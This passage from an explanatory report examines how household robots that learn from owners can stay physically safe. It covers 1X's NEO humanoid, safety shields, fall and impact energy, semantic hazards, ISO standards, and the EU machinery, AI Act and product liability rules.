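Learning the limit from people suits harms that they can see, that are frequent or mild enough to be shown to them, and that depend on the home. For example, people could judge how close the robot's arm may pass to a nervous guest, or whether it may carry drinks over a laptop. A few hundred labels could settle such questions, provided the people affected are among those who answer.

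Even an extra restriction can be dangerous if it blocks the robot's retreat. Suppose the arm has learned never to move over the laptop, and a child leans in from the other side. If the arm can retreat only over the laptop, it has to do so. The shield's verified stop or retreat therefore needs priority over the learned limit, which should restrict only the arm's ordinary movements.

A learned limit can't replace the written one for severe, rare harms, because the feedback will probably contain no example of them. It is also unsuitable for dangers people can't perceive, such as a force that would injure a trapped hand or a stopping distance that is slightly too long. Engineers can measure those quantities without waiting for an accident. People's labels can also help engineers find rules they missed. If several families mark runs as unsafe because the arm pulled on a cord, an engineer can reproduce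 the problem with a plastic pitcher, write a rule and test it before it reaches other homes.

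## Humanoid robots sold for homes

A humanoid robot can walk into any room, so a guest can't avoid it just by stepping out of reach, as they could with the bolted-down kitchen arm. Its owner may also ask it to do a chore that nobody has tested in a similar home. The main example in this section is NEO, a 5-foot-6-inch, two-legged robot from the California company 1X.

1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), called it "the world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot" and offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries in 2026.

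### What buyers have received

Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025), the $200 deposit buys a place on a waitlist. The terms describe the published specifications as a general illustration, not a warranty.

The company has since started production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. But The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that 1X first used the robots for its own testing, including a program in homes. On November 3, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" and repeated the chief executive's promise that it would enter homes in 2026.

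The public evidence about NEO therefore comes almost entirely from 1X's own tests and from demonstrations, and neither gives a rate of falls, breakages or injuries. Tesla is further behind with its humanoid, Optimus. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk blames the hands, durability and AI for the delay.

### What NEO does alone

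1X says on its product page that NEO "works autonomously by default". At launch, the company promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely.

Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried NEO in its first independent demonstration. The robot, controlled by a person in a virtual reality headset, took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the robot did nothing autonomously in that demonstration. Daring Fireball called the product a scam and predicted that 1X would never achieve any practical degree of autonomy.

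That verdict looks too harsh after the technical post that 1X (2026) published in January. It describes a world model that produces NEO's movements in three steps:

1. A neural network receives a camera image and a written instruction, and generates a video of NEO doing the task.
2. A second network works out which joint movements would produce that video.
3. The robot carries out those movements.

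The video network learned mostly from the internet. 1X added 900 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint and 70 hours of robot data, nearly all of which covered picking up and placing objects. NEO could then attempt tasks missing from its robot data, including some that involved two hands or another person.

1X had NEO attempt each of eight tasks 30 times. It had some success at six, such as grabbing a bag of chips and opening a sliding door, but none at pouring cereal or drawing a smiley face. On a separate task, pulling a tissue from a box, it succeeded 30% of the time. When 1X generated eight videos and chose the best, the rate rose to 45%. If each of these rates is also based on 30 attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

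NEO has some autonomy, for single actions lasting about five seconds. It also reacts very slowly, because generating the video takes 11 seconds and extracting the movements takes one more. NEO therefore starts to move 12 seconds after the camera image and finishes after 17. A toddler crawling at half a meter per second can cover 6 meters before NEO starts to move. The shield on Thumm and Althoff's simulated arm checked the arm's movement 250 times a second. 1X's post doesn't mention a shield, and it lists replanning during a task as future work. A robot that works this way near people needs a faster, lower-level safety mechanism.

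The generated videos also tend to be too optimistic. NEO's real hand sometimes stops short of an object or overshoots it, even though the hand in the video reached it. As with other imagined behavior, an owner who approved the video would not have approved what the robot then does.

### Who teaches it

An Expert does a chore and supplies training data at the same time. A human operator can also recognize dangers for which nobody has written a rule, though the near fall at the dishwasher happened under human control. An operator sees the home only through the robot's cameras and can't feel whether a surface is soft or fragile, as Road to VR points out. There is probably some delay too. If the robot takes half a second to respond to an event, a NEO walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 70 cm before it responds.

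1X also advertises that owners can pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone and a headset. An owner with no training may then be controlling the robot from another city while a guest stands next to it.

It is less clear what NEO learns from its owner. It remembers earlier conversations and adapts its answers to them. 1X trains Redwood, the AI model it introduced in 2025 to run the robot, on both successes and failures, and delivers new abilities through software updates. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Journal* that owners can decide how much data to share, but that "if we don't have your data, we can't make the product better".

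Owners choose the chores, the schedule and how much data to share, but neither the product pages nor the technical post describes asking them which of two behaviors they prefer. For its world model, 1X had annotators accept or reject generated videos based on whether they were physically plausible, showed the task completed and matched what NEO's body can do. The annotators were not asked whether they would want to sit beside the robot. 1X used the acceptance rates to compare ways of training the network.

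In the headline of a press release from the same month, 1X says that NEO is "Starting to Learn On Its Own", but its technical post describes this as a future goal. The company hopes for a robot that can "teach itself to master any task in any home", with exploration driven by the robot's own experience. According to 1X, the robot doesn't need to perform perfectly to begin improving this way, and some success on many tasks is enough.

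That is probably true of the learning, but it leaves out the harm that failures can do. At a 30% success rate, NEO fails seven times in ten, which doesn't matter if it crumples tissues but might hurt someone if it drops casserole dishes. 1X doesn't say in the post how it would limit such trials. Owners can also start them without waiting for a formal learning program, because the company's AI page invites them to ask NEO for anything and watch it try, and each new kind of request is an exploratory trial in the owner's home.

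### Hot, heavy and sharp things

Børnich has said that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy, which would rule out the coffee delivery in the earlier examples. Owners can also keep the robot out of parts of the home, and The Robot Report describes these "no go" zones as a privacy feature.

A forbidden zone is comparatively easy to enforce because NEO needs only a map and a good estimate of its position. To obey a ban on hot objects, it has to detect which objects are hot, and a mug of coffee looks much the same at 85 °C as at 25 °C. A kitchen knife is hard to see under a dishcloth.

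It is also unclear how strictly the ban applies. Two of the eight tasks in 1X's January tests were ironing a shirt and steaming one, but the post doesn't state whether the iron and steamer were on. If they were, at least the research version of NEO handles hot things. Otherwise, the tests provide little evidence about whether it can do these chores.

### Cutting the power makes it fall

Thumm and colleagues' shield uses a full stop as its fallback, which is safe only because their robot arm is bolted to a table. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints slightly to stay upright, so it needs power, working sensors and a working controller even to stand still. If someone presses an emergency button that cuts the power, the robot falls.

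The published specifications are enough to estimate how hard. NEO weighs 29.94 kg, so at its walking speed of 1.4 meters per second its kinetic energy is

½ × 29.94 × 1.4² ≈ 29 joules

If its center of mass is halfway up its body, at 0.84 meters, a fall to the floor releases up to

29.94 × 9.81 × 0.84 ≈ 247 joules

This is more than eight times its energy when walking. The table also includes the heaviest load 1X says NEO can carry, 24.95 kg, held 1 meter above the floor.

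| Situation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Walking at 1.4 m/s | 29 |
| Walking at 1.4 m/s with a full load | 54 |
| Falling from standing | 247 |
| Falling from standing with a full load | 491 |
| Running at its listed top speed of 6.2 m/s | 575 |

Much of a fall's energy goes into the floor and the robot, and NEO's soft covering would spread the rest over a larger area. But SARA shield's limit for a blunt contact with the chest was 1.6 joules, so a fall could exceed it even if less than 1% of the energy reached the person. NEO's low weight greatly reduces the energy of a fall. A robot of the same height that weighed 70 kg would release about 577 joules.

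The danger also depends on how the robot falls. If NEO toppled like a rigid pole, it could hit anything within 1.68 meters of its feet, and its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second. The fall would take roughly 1.2 seconds from a lean of 5 degrees, which is long enough for an alert adult to get out of the way but not for a baby on the floor. Because outside forces can move its joints easily, NEO might instead crumple at the knees and land closer to where it stood.

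A shield for a biped needs a different safe state to retreat to. Kneeling and sitting are obvious candidates, and 1X says that NEO's walking controller can do both, though it presents them as ordinary mobility. Getting into either position takes time and power. The controller was also trained with reinforcement learning, so a shield that relied on it would depend on learned behavior when a proof matters most. Engineers could test the maneuver thousands of times in simulation and on padded floors to support a claim about how likely it is to succeed, but the inductive safety proof used for Thumm and colleagues' arm would require a guarantee that it will.

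Stopping only the arms and leaving the legs to balance can still make NEO less stable, because Redwood controls walking and handling together so that the robot can lean and brace itself while it works. For example, NEO might rest one hand on the counter while reaching into a low cupboard with the other. If a child puts her fingers near the hand on the counter, a shield that pulls this hand away protects her fingers but removes one of the robot's supports.

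A remote operator has the same problem. If the internet connection drops, an arm can simply stop, but NEO has to keep balancing by itself. These difficulties are one reason balancing robots need their own safety standard.

### Blows from hands and feet

1X lists a top hand speed of 8.0 meters per second for NEO. Merritt (2026) describes the robot as slow-moving, and the software may well keep the hand far below that speed, but the motors can evidently reach it. If the hand acts like a mass of 0.5 kg in a collision, which is a guess, it would carry 16 joules at full speed. It would have to move slower than 0.66 meters per second to stay within SARA shield's limit of 0.11 joules for the face. The limit for the face is relevant because a picture on 1X's AI page shows NEO brushing a man's hair.

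The company's main figure for impacts is a head injury criterion below 250. Car safety engineers use this criterion to combine how sharply a head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. If the acceleration is constant, the value is

duration in seconds × (acceleration in g)^2.5

An acceleration of 75 g for 5 thousandths of a second gives a head injury criterion of about 244. US crash tests allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for one the size of a one-year-old, so a value below 250 is somewhat reassuring. But the specifications don't include which part of the robot hit the head, how fast it was moving, or whether the test included a fall. The criterion also doesn't cover injuries such as a trapped finger.

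In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned its executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called the allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

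The complaint gives only one side, and the gash in the door doesn't show what the robot would do to a person. But impact force is easy to measure. If Figure published results from tests like those Thumm and colleagues ran with a certified measuring device, outsiders could judge the physical claim without deciding why Gruendel lost his job.

Legs can injure people too. A video from June 2026 shows a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a child. A shield covering only the arms would not prevent such kicks, though one video is not enough to estimate how often they happen. A small child's head may also be within reach of a robot's foot.

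Even a shield that covered the legs might have no safe command to choose after someone bumps into the robot. A biped that is knocked off balance has to put a foot down quickly to avoid falling. If a child is sitting where the foot needs to go, the robot can step on her or fall, possibly onto her. The shield would therefore have to act earlier, by keeping the robot from walking so close to a child.

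### Bleach beside the food

1X advertises that NEO can tidy rooms and organize shelves. Suppose the robot puts an open bottle of bleach next to a bowl of salad. It has touched nobody, moved slowly and stayed out of every forbidden zone. A shield that checks distance and force would not intervene, because the danger depends on what the objects are.

Better hands don't solve this either. NEO's newer hands have touch sensors and force control, which should help the robot avoid crushing a glass, but touch sensors can't tell a bottle of bleach from a bottle of vinegar. Vargas (2026) also notes, in *Home robots can already walk*, that the robot still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

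Researchers call this kind of hazard semantic. In March 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests for such hazards with questions about whether a robot's behavior would be desirable or dangerous. They generated many of the situations from photographs of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries, which gives the benchmark a firmer basis than a list of accidents that engineers imagined.

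They also had language models write "constitutions", sets of written rules for a robot, and revise them when a rule turned out to be too crude. For example, a flat ban on handling knives would stop a robot from setting the table. With the best of these constitutions, a model agreed with the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people.

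An error rate of about 16% is far too high for a hard limit. The benchmark contains many more dangerous situations than an ordinary day does, so this rate doesn't estimate how often a robot would do something dangerous at home. The error rate in such situations could also be higher in a real home, because a model that knows bleach doesn't belong beside food may still fail to notice the bottle behind the cereal.

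A second version, which Abhishek Jindal and colleagues presented later in 2025, comes closer to that problem. It includes generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, and tests whether a model notices the danger and intervenes. The researchers also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot, such as the heaviest object it may lift. NEO's ban on hot, heavy and sharp things is one such limit. But these tests still measure judgments about pictures, and a correct judgment helps only if the robot acts on it before the bottle is on the table.

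For now, such a model makes most sense as an additional check that, like a learned limit, can veto a plan but can't loosen the limits on speed and force. NEO's long pause before each movement would leave time for the check. A simple written rule may also suit the bleach case. An engineer could ban NEO from handling any cleaning products, but then it couldn't clean the bathroom.

### Practice in real homes

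Physical Intelligence, a California robotics company, has come closest to the kind of learning that 1X hopes for. In November 2025 it published RECAP, a method that refines a robot's policy by reinforcement learning on the physical machine. A two-armed robot first learns from demonstrations and then practices by itself, and a human operator can take over to correct it when it starts to go wrong. A neural network trained on all these runs predicts how close the robot is to finishing, and the policy learns to favor actions that bring the predicted finish closer.

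On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One trained robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

Its safeguards were mostly practical. A person could intervene during practice, and the company retrained the policy between rounds of data collection, so it didn't change in the middle of a run. Mistakes with laundry also do little harm, and a robot that doesn't balance on two legs can stop without falling. None of this guarantees safety. The reward depends on whether the robot finishes the task and how quickly, so it doesn't discourage a fast movement past someone's face.

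A company could copy some of these precautions for NEO. Owners can already schedule chores for times when they are out, and a robot that practices in an empty home can't hit or fall on a person. In the evening, the owner could compare clips of the real runs instead of the world model's overly optimistic videos. The owner would still have to consider any pets, the stove and anything the robot left on the kitchen table.

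## What standards and European law require of a robot that keeps learning

For now, a company like 1X largely decides how much trial and error to allow in a customer's home. In the European Union, makers will have less freedom from 20 January 2027, when a new machinery regulation starts to apply. It includes rules for machines that learn, but builds on a procedure that engineers have long used for saws and presses. The maker studies the machine before selling it, reduces each risk and documents the result. This is harder for a robot that keeps learning, because a year later it may no longer behave as it did when the maker studied it.

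### Risk assessment for the kitchen arm

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the maker to first define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any foreseeable misuse. The maker must then list the hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decide which risks need reducing.

For the kitchen arm, the limits would cover which mugs it carries, how full they are, and who may be nearby. A predictable misuse is handing it a pan of soup. The hazards include scalds, blows, trapped fingers and a mug falling on a bare foot. The maker can't rank these risks by frequency alone, because a scald is rare but severe, while a light bump may be common but mild.

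The Regulation also fixes the order in which the maker must reduce risks:

1. **Design the hazard out, or make it as small as possible.** By Log's calculation of burns through clothing, a coffee machine that pours at 80 °C instead of 90 °C removes about 95% of the damage from a spill, even if the arm's policy is wrong and its camera fails. A mug with a tight lid reduces how much can spill.
2. **Add protective measures for the risks that remain.** For the arm, these would include a shield, a limit on how far the mug may tilt and a sensor that detects a slipping grip.
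3. **Tell users about whatever risk is left.** The manual could advise keeping toddlers away from the table, but a guest will never read it.

Other provisions require the maker to take steps against injury from hot materials and to prevent anything the machine holds from falling or flying out. An emergency stop that threw coffee out of the mug would break the second rule even if it prevented a collision. The maker would need a lid, or gentler braking that starts farther from the person.

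### ISO 13482 and related standards

Laws like this state goals, while technical standards provide more detailed requirements and tests. Standards are usually voluntary, but if a product meets a harmonized standard, authorities in the EU presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonized standard is one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal.

The main standard for household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which it divides into mobile servants, physical assistants such as some exoskeletons, and robots that carry people. It treats wrong autonomous decisions as a separate hazard. A maker can reduce this risk by making the decisions more reliable or, as a shield does, by limiting the harm a wrong decision can cause.

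A revision of the standard is nearly complete. The public draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to service robots in both homes and businesses, drops the clauses on carrying people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. For most hazards, the draft follows the Machinery Regulation's order of design first, then safeguards, then information for users, and also covers how the maker should test the result. The hazards include collisions, loss of balance, power failure, mental stress and people not noticing the robot. A separate chapter covers control functions such as stopping and limits on speed, force and working space.

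In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition was still current. The 2024 draft has a clause on autonomous decisions but none devoted to learning after sale. It excludes medical devices, toys, flying robots and most robot vacuum cleaners. It is mainly about human safety, so a broken dish matters little unless the pieces could hurt someone. The draft also warns makers to check whether data in several older standards are suitable for children and elderly people. This check matters for home robots because standards for factory machines usually assume healthy adults.

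Several other standards cover related machines:

- **ISO 10218**, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the workplaces built around them. It is useful to makers of household arms for its limits on contact, but it assumes that an employer controls who comes near the robot.
- **ISO 25785-1**, still in preparation, is for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. It addresses the problem that cutting the power makes such a robot fall, but for workplaces and not for homes.
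- **UL 3300**, from the American standards organization UL, covers service, communication, education and entertainment robots, including those for consumers.

ISO is also planning a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), it was a working draft in April. The planned scope excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids, bases and molten metal, so the standard would not cover the danger of a robot putting bleach next to a salad.

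### Allowed failures per hour

A safeguard can fail too, so the maker has to decide how reliable it must be. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 bases this on how severe the injury could be, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. The required reliability is often given as a performance level, a grade from a to e defined in ISO 13849-1. Each level allows a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that stop the safety function from working when someone needs it.

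| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure per |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1.1 years |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 years |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |

The years in the last column are calculated for a machine that runs day and night. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d by default for the safety functions of industrial robots.

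A learned policy that is right 99% of the time can still make dangerous errors far more often than these levels allow. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, it errs 100 times, or about four times an hour. Most of those errors are harmless, such as setting a mug down slightly off center. If one error in 10,000 is dangerous, the robot makes a dangerous one every 100 days, or about 0.0004 per hour. This is four times the upper limit for level a and more than 400 times the limit for level d. To meet level d, the robot could make at most one dangerous error in about 417 million movements.

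The comparison is imperfect because performance levels mainly describe parts that break at random. Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on each component, how often the system tests itself, and whether a second component can take over. There is no such data for a neural network, and its errors are not random in the same way. If a network fails to recognize a child under a blanket, it will probably fail again the next time. A second copy of the same network will make the same mistake, whereas two brakes are much less likely to fail together.

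Testing can't easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once per million hours on average, a maker would need about three million hours of testing without a failure. A thousand robot arms running continuously could do this in 125 days, but the maker would have to start again whenever the policy changed.

The usual solution is to require a performance level only of the safety functions and let the policy above them make mistakes. A shield of level d would then stop the dangerous movements. The shield also has to detect its own faults quickly, because the robot keeps relying on it to catch the policy's mistakes. If the policy proposed a dangerous movement every 100 days, a broken shield might go unnoticed for weeks before someone got hurt, but with one every 15 minutes there would be almost no time to find the fault.

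### What the Machinery Regulation requires of machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation may not cover every household robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. One example in the recitals, which explain the Regulation's purpose, is a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a maker could argue that a kitchen arm or even a humanoid is one, though the exclusion would not apply to the same arm sold to a café. The electrical and radio laws also require protection against mechanical dangers, but they have no comparable rules on learning. However, the draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, so its drafters evidently expect the Regulation to cover at least some of these robots.

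For machines it does cover, the Regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, as part of the intended evolution of the machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A maker who sells an arm that learns its owner's preferences must therefore assess the hazards of the behaviour it may learn as well as those of its behaviour when sold.

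The most important rule for preference learning concerns the safety functions, whose limits the maker must set in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase.

This could rule out shield settings like those on Cosner and colleagues' four-legged robot, where a user's answers had moved the settings outside the range covered by the safety proof. A company selling such a robot would have to either restrict the search to the range the proof covers or produce other evidence that the settings are safe. The same applies if a language model can raise the speed at which an arm may touch someone.

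The Regulation doesn't define "hazardous situation", and the strictness of the rule depends on what the term means. In the broadest sense, carrying hot coffee past a person is always hazardous and any increase in speed makes it worse, so the owner could hardly adjust anything. A more workable reading allows changes as long as the risk stays within what the maker assessed and reduced before sale.

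A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space. This is easy to apply to the kitchen arm, which carries drinks between a counter and a table. It is much harder to apply to NEO, because 1X invites owners to have it try any task. A maker could define the task as "household chores", but would then have to assess the hazards of every such chore. A narrower list would be easier to defend, and the maker could extend it through updates as it tests more chores.

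The machine's control system must allow people to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It must also record data about the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. The log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years. If a shield checks an arm's movement 250 times a second for an hour a day, it makes about 330 million checks a year. Makers may prefer to store only the checks where the shield intervened, but the Regulation doesn't specify whether that is enough. It provides for these records only so that the maker can demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, and therefore gives an injured guest no right to see them.

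The law also requires makers to adapt their protection against moving parts to the psychological stress that people may feel when they share a space with the machine. A robot that learns how closely a nervous guest wants its arm to pass could help its maker meet this requirement, provided the arm's physical limits stay in place. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is about to do and why.

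Robots that move around on their own must also work inside a protected enclosure, have sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, they need a function that lets a supervisor stop them remotely or send them to a safe position, and they may not operate while this function is inactive. It is unclear who would supervise a household robot while its owner is asleep.

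A two-legged robot like NEO can't fully satisfy two more basic rules, that a machine must be stable enough not to fall and that a power failure must not create a hazardous situation. The Regulation allows a maker to come as close as the state of the art permits, but an authority could object that a robot on a wide wheeled base can do many of the same chores without falling over.

### When an outside body must check the machine

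For most machines, the maker can check compliance itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. But if a safety function relies on self-evolving behavior and machine learning, the Regulation requires the maker to involve a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities have approved to assess compliance. The body can examine a sample of the product, the maker's whole quality system or each machine.

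If the learned safety function is built into a robot, this outside assessment covers only that function. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to parts of the kitchen arm.

| Part of the arm | Outside assessment? |
|---|---|
| Preference model that chooses speed and path within fixed limits | no, because it has no safety function |
| Built-in shield with rules written by engineers | no, because it doesn't learn |
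| Person detector that keeps learning and decides when the arm must stop | yes |
| Person detector trained before sale and then left unchanged | depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| Learned limit that only adds caution | no, unless the maker relies on it to reduce a risk |

The fourth row may matter most in practice, since many robots recognize people with a network that doesn't change after sale. In ordinary language, such a network has stopped evolving, but its behavior still came from data instead of written rules, which is the main reason it is hard to check. Cristal Standards (2025), a company blog, notes that the Regulation gives no technical definition of the term and argues that it covers more than many engineers assume. If the narrow reading prevails, makers can avoid the outside assessment by freezing the network, even though freezing it doesn't make it better at recognizing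 people.

The rule gives makers a good reason to keep preference learning separate from safety. If the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, the maker can change the policy often without sending each version to a notified body. If the shield and the policy share a network, every preference update may also change the safety function.

### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, including some AI used as a safety component in a product. These duties cover risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They would have applied directly to machinery from August 2027.

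In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how and when the AI Act's requirements apply to machinery. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational safety organization EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a maker will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

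A robot that counts as a household appliance with Wi-Fi would instead be treated as radio equipment, which stays under the AI Act's direct rules. Those rules also start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but they treat the AI as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, and radio equipment often doesn't.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the recitals leave out AI meant solely for convenience, automation or user assistance. That would seem to exempt a model that learns how the owner likes coffee delivered. However, the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A preference model's failure could injure someone unless a reliable shield below it limits the result to an annoyance.

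In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two European trade union leaders, Ståhl and Romani (2026), criticize the delay. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a colleague and keeps no record that would explain why, and they argue that standards can't replace protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses their concern, since its own rules on learning and records apply from January 2027. But those rules would not give the forklift driver a right to see the record, and the AI Act's duties to monitor machines after sale and report serious incidents will apply up to 18 months later. These monitoring and reporting duties are some of the most useful in the package for a robot that keeps changing in the home.

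In the meantime, makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply. Only one such standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

### Liability for what the robot learns

Liability law decides who pays for the accidents that safety law fails to prevent. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if nobody proves they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

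Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The 2022 proposal for a new directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, would have required courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment. According to the summary *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the final directive also mentions a product's ability to gain new features.

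Suppose the kitchen arm was slow when it left the factory, became faster after a hundred answers from a hurried owner, and then scalded a guest. If the cause lies in software that the maker still controls, the maker is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the arm had no defect when it was sold. The directive's recitals also state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

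The guest would still have to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the owner were scalded instead, the maker might owe her less because her answers helped cause the accident, but they would not reduce what it owes the guest. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognized, so a guest who was merely frightened would get nothing.

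### The United States

The US has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning. Companies can sell most consumer products without prior approval, and standards such as UL 3300 are generally voluntary unless a law, a retailer or an insurer requires them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls, and companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Injured people can sue under state law, which varies. Employers also have duties under federal and state workplace safety law.

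The American system mostly acts after a product reaches the market. It lets a company improve a robot quickly, but the first clear evidence that an update was dangerous may be an injury. A company that sells the same robot in Europe and the United States will probably do the European risk assessment for both, though it could allow more learning in American homes.

### Is a preference update a modification?

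An update to the owner's estimated preferences could count as a new product, a foreseen adjustment or a substantial modification. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

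Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again, except private owners who modify a machine for their own use.

| Change to the kitchen arm | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The owner's answers change its speed within the range the maker tested | foreseen adjustment |
| An update from the maker lets it pour boiling water, a task it had not planned, and the arm needs a new protective device tied into its safety controls | substantial modification, so the maker assesses the arm again |
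| The owner removes the speed limit, and the arm then needs such a device | substantial modification, but the owner does not become a manufacturer |
| A café does the same to its own arm | substantial modification, and the café takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| The owner's answers push the arm into behavior nobody assessed | probably a fault in the original design |

An ordinary preference update is therefore a foreseen adjustment, because the maker sold the arm as one that learns. This means the maker does not have to repeat the assessment after every answer from the user, but only if the original assessment covered everything those answers could lead to.

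The last row is the hardest. The arm's learning may make an accident more likely without requiring a new guard, in which case the change doesn't meet the definition of a substantial modification. Even if it did, it would be odd to hold the owner responsible for answering the robot's questions. It makes more sense to apply the rule against hazardous changes during learning. If the owner's answers could make the arm dangerous, the maker should have prevented that before sale and has to correct the problem once it finds out.

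The classification also affects liability. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Under the recitals of the liability directive, continuous learning can count as such a modification. Ordinary preference updates would not restart the period, because if they did, it might never end.

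To treat updates as foreseen adjustments, the maker would first have to define every setting that the owner's answers can lead to and show that the arm is safe at each one. Testing them one by one is rarely practical. Ten values each for speed, distance and height give 1,000 combinations. Testing each combination 3,000 times, enough to support a claim of less than one accident in 1,000 runs, would take three million runs in one kitchen alone.

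A shield like Thumm and colleagues' makes the task much smaller, because its proof holds for any policy. The maker could show once that the shield works and that preference updates can't change its settings. The maker would still have to assess harms that the shield doesn't cover, such as spills, and check that the proof's assumptions about how people move still hold as the robot learns.

The maker should also keep monitoring the arm after sale. If the shield used to stop it once a day and now stops it 20 times, the owner's answers have probably led the policy toward movements that the shield blocks. Every setting may still be within the approved range, but each hard stop could spill the coffee. The version log would help the maker check whether a change in the safety software caused the extra stops. If preference updates caused them, the maker needs a similar log of those updates to restore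 an earlier version.

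## When a preference conflicts with a safety limit

A robot's learned preferences can conflict with its safety limit even if its owner never asks for anything dangerous. For example, an owner in a hurry may be shown two possible deliveries at a time by her kitchen arm, and each time pick the one that is faster and passes closer to her guest. After enough answers, the arm predicts that she would most like a delivery that the limit forbids. What it does next depends on whether her answers can change the limit or only the arm's predictions about what she likes.

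### One owner and five designs

Suppose again that the mug must not move while it is within 30 cm of the guest. The arm adds a 28 cm margin for camera error and movement during braking, so it starts braking when the camera measures 58 cm to the guest. The table applies these invented numbers to five designs.

| Design | What the owner's answers can change | Arm brakes at | Closest the moving mug can get |
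|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | how many points speed and closeness earn against a penalty for risk | wherever the total score is highest | no lower bound |
| Fixed limit | speed and path, as long as the limit holds | 58 cm, or 93 cm at twice the speed | 30 cm |
| Approved modes | which tested preset the arm uses | 93 cm for the fastest preset | 30 cm |
| Adjustable margin | the reserve, here cut from 28 cm to 10 | 40 cm | 12 cm |
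| Adjustable limit | the 30 cm itself, here cut to 10 | 38 cm | 10 cm |

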